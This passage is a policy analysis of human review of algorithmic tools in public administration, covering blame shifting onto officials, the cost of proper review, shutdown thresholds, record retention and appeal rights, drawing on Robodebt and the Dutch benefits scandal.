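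Albright argues that a recommendation shields Kentucky judges from blame, which seems to contradict Elish. Both can be right if blame depends on whether the official followed the recommendation, because she loses that protection when she overrides the tool and the outcome is bad. She therefore has a reason to agree with the tool even when she has doubts, and a rule that makes her "responsible" without changing this difference in blame may strengthen the pressure to agree.

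### What defenders of human review reply

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this criticism and still object to the alternative. Without a named person, a claimant has nobody to tell that her payslips are in a drawer or that her child was in hospital. In Allegheny County, workers kept the tool from widening the gap in investigations between Black children and others. Defenders add that oversight often fails because reviewers aren't given what they need. If an official has ninety seconds for each file, no access to the reasons and a manager who questions every override, that official's failure isn't evidence against review by someone with time, authority and records.

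Spatola similarly criticises policymakers for confusing a person's presence with a person's judgement. He asks whether staff have enough time to examine an output and whether they can override it in practice. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues in effect that even good reviewers come too late, because designers have already fixed the objectives and the weights. The home-care official can correct a false figure in her table, but she can't easily see that somebody gave cost twice the weight of accessibility.

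The defenders' conditions also cost money. Suppose an office handles 10,000 files a year and a tool cuts the work on each from 30 minutes to 10, saving about 3,300 hours, or the work of roughly two full-time officials. If a proper review adds 15 minutes per file, the saving drops to about 800 hours. An office that bought the tool to cut staff will be reluctant to spend three quarters of the saving on checking its recommendations, and the savings target in the Dutch tax administration shows what such pressure can do. Defenders should therefore say how much review time they require before an office buys a tool, and accept that some tools will then not be worth buying.

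The two sides could agree on some of the evidence. Green wants agencies to demonstrate that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their case for public approval. A suitable test would have ordinary officials, with their normal caseload, review copies of old files, some with wrong scores. Green should soften his position if the officials and the tool together made clearly fewer errors than the tool alone, and still did a year later. Defenders of human oversight should soften theirs if officials with enough time and full records corrected no more mistakes than they introduced.

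Testing Elish's theory requires different evidence, about what happened after known failures. A researcher could collect cases in which an official followed a tool's wrong advice, and record whether the agency disciplined the official, the manager who approved the tool, or nobody. If the consequences fell mostly on managers and suppliers, there would be little sign of a crumple zone. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record for government offices.

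### Who chose the weights, and who can stop the tool

An institution has to make some decisions that a reviewer of individual files cannot. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as bad data, from political ones, such as never deciding how much fairness should count against efficiency. An analyst can correct administrative errors, but political ones need someone with a mandate. In the ministry, a director or minister should approve the weights in writing before anyone rates the options, and the file should include her name and reasons. If a supplier's default weights stay in place because nobody looked at them, the file should show that too.

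EU law already requires something like this at a later step. A public body that invites bids and judges them on several criteria must generally publish the weight of each criterion in advance, and losing bidders can challenge the result. If the region decides to buy a system from a company, these rules will govern the tender. They don't cover the earlier, more important choice between buying, building, joining the neighbour and doing nothing.

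Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off and a rule for when to do it. That person's budget shouldn't depend on the tool. Santoro suggests setting thresholds in advance, such as a drop in performance that triggers a review or a temporary shutdown. For example, if random reviews of 200 files usually find about 14 errors, a review would rarely find 25 by chance, so an office could agree to suspend its tool at 25. The government received early warnings about Robodebt from several sources, but it had no agreed point at which warnings would force it to stop the scheme.

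Frontline staff often see the problems first. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency consult them when it designs programmes and set up a process for managers to answer their feedback. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical soundness. An outside auditor doesn't work for the office that wants the tool, so they can ask for a shutdown without risking their career there.

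### What to keep, and for how long

To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs the tool's input data, the software version, the score the official saw and the official's reasons. The reviewer needs the original score because recalculating it later may give a different number, as happened in Allegheny County.

The supplier may own the software, so the contract has to guarantee access. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments that license a system to obtain every released version and to keep the right to test it for an audit or a court case and to bring in outside examiners. If the home-care ministry signs a contract without these terms, it may later be unable to explain a two-year-old refusal because the company has since replaced the model.

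The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is far too short for benefits, since the Dutch tax administration sometimes checked claims five years after paying them, and Robodebt covered payments about as old. A sensible rule would be to keep the records for as long as the benefits office can reclaim the money, plus the time allowed for an appeal. If the office has deleted the records, it should lose the right to reclaim.

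### How a citizen appeals

To appeal, a claimant needs to know that software played a part, which facts about her it used and what would change the result. Dutch parents received demands for evidence without learning what was missing, so they couldn't answer even when they were right. The Dutch House of Representatives recommended better-funded legal aid and a right to personal contact with the government.

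The office should also carry the burden of proof, particularly when it wants money back. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency generally not begin or continue to recover a debt while someone is disputing it. This removes the pressure to pay an incorrect debt to stop the demands. It delays the recovery of genuine debts, but most people who owe money will still owe it after a six-month delay.

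Individual appeals correct very few errors if the rule itself is wrong. Suppose 400,000 people receive unlawful debts, 1% of them appeal and all of them win. The office corrects 4,000 cases and keeps collecting from the other 396,000. It can treat its defeats as minor. The Commission therefore recommended that the agency pass tribunal decisions with wider legal importance to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such decisions, including those made at the first stage. An office could add a rule that two or three similar defeats suspend the method for everyone until a lawyer from outside the programme has reviewed it.

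These duties are harder to apply to a choice between policies, because there is usually no individual decision for anyone to contest. If the ministry picks the company's system because of a wrong number in the table, an 85-year-old applicant who can't use the new forms may be able to appeal her own refusal, but not the ranking. Her best chance is for the ministry to publish the table, the weights and the name of the person who approved them, so that an auditor, a journalist or a member of the regional parliament can ask about the missing access logs.
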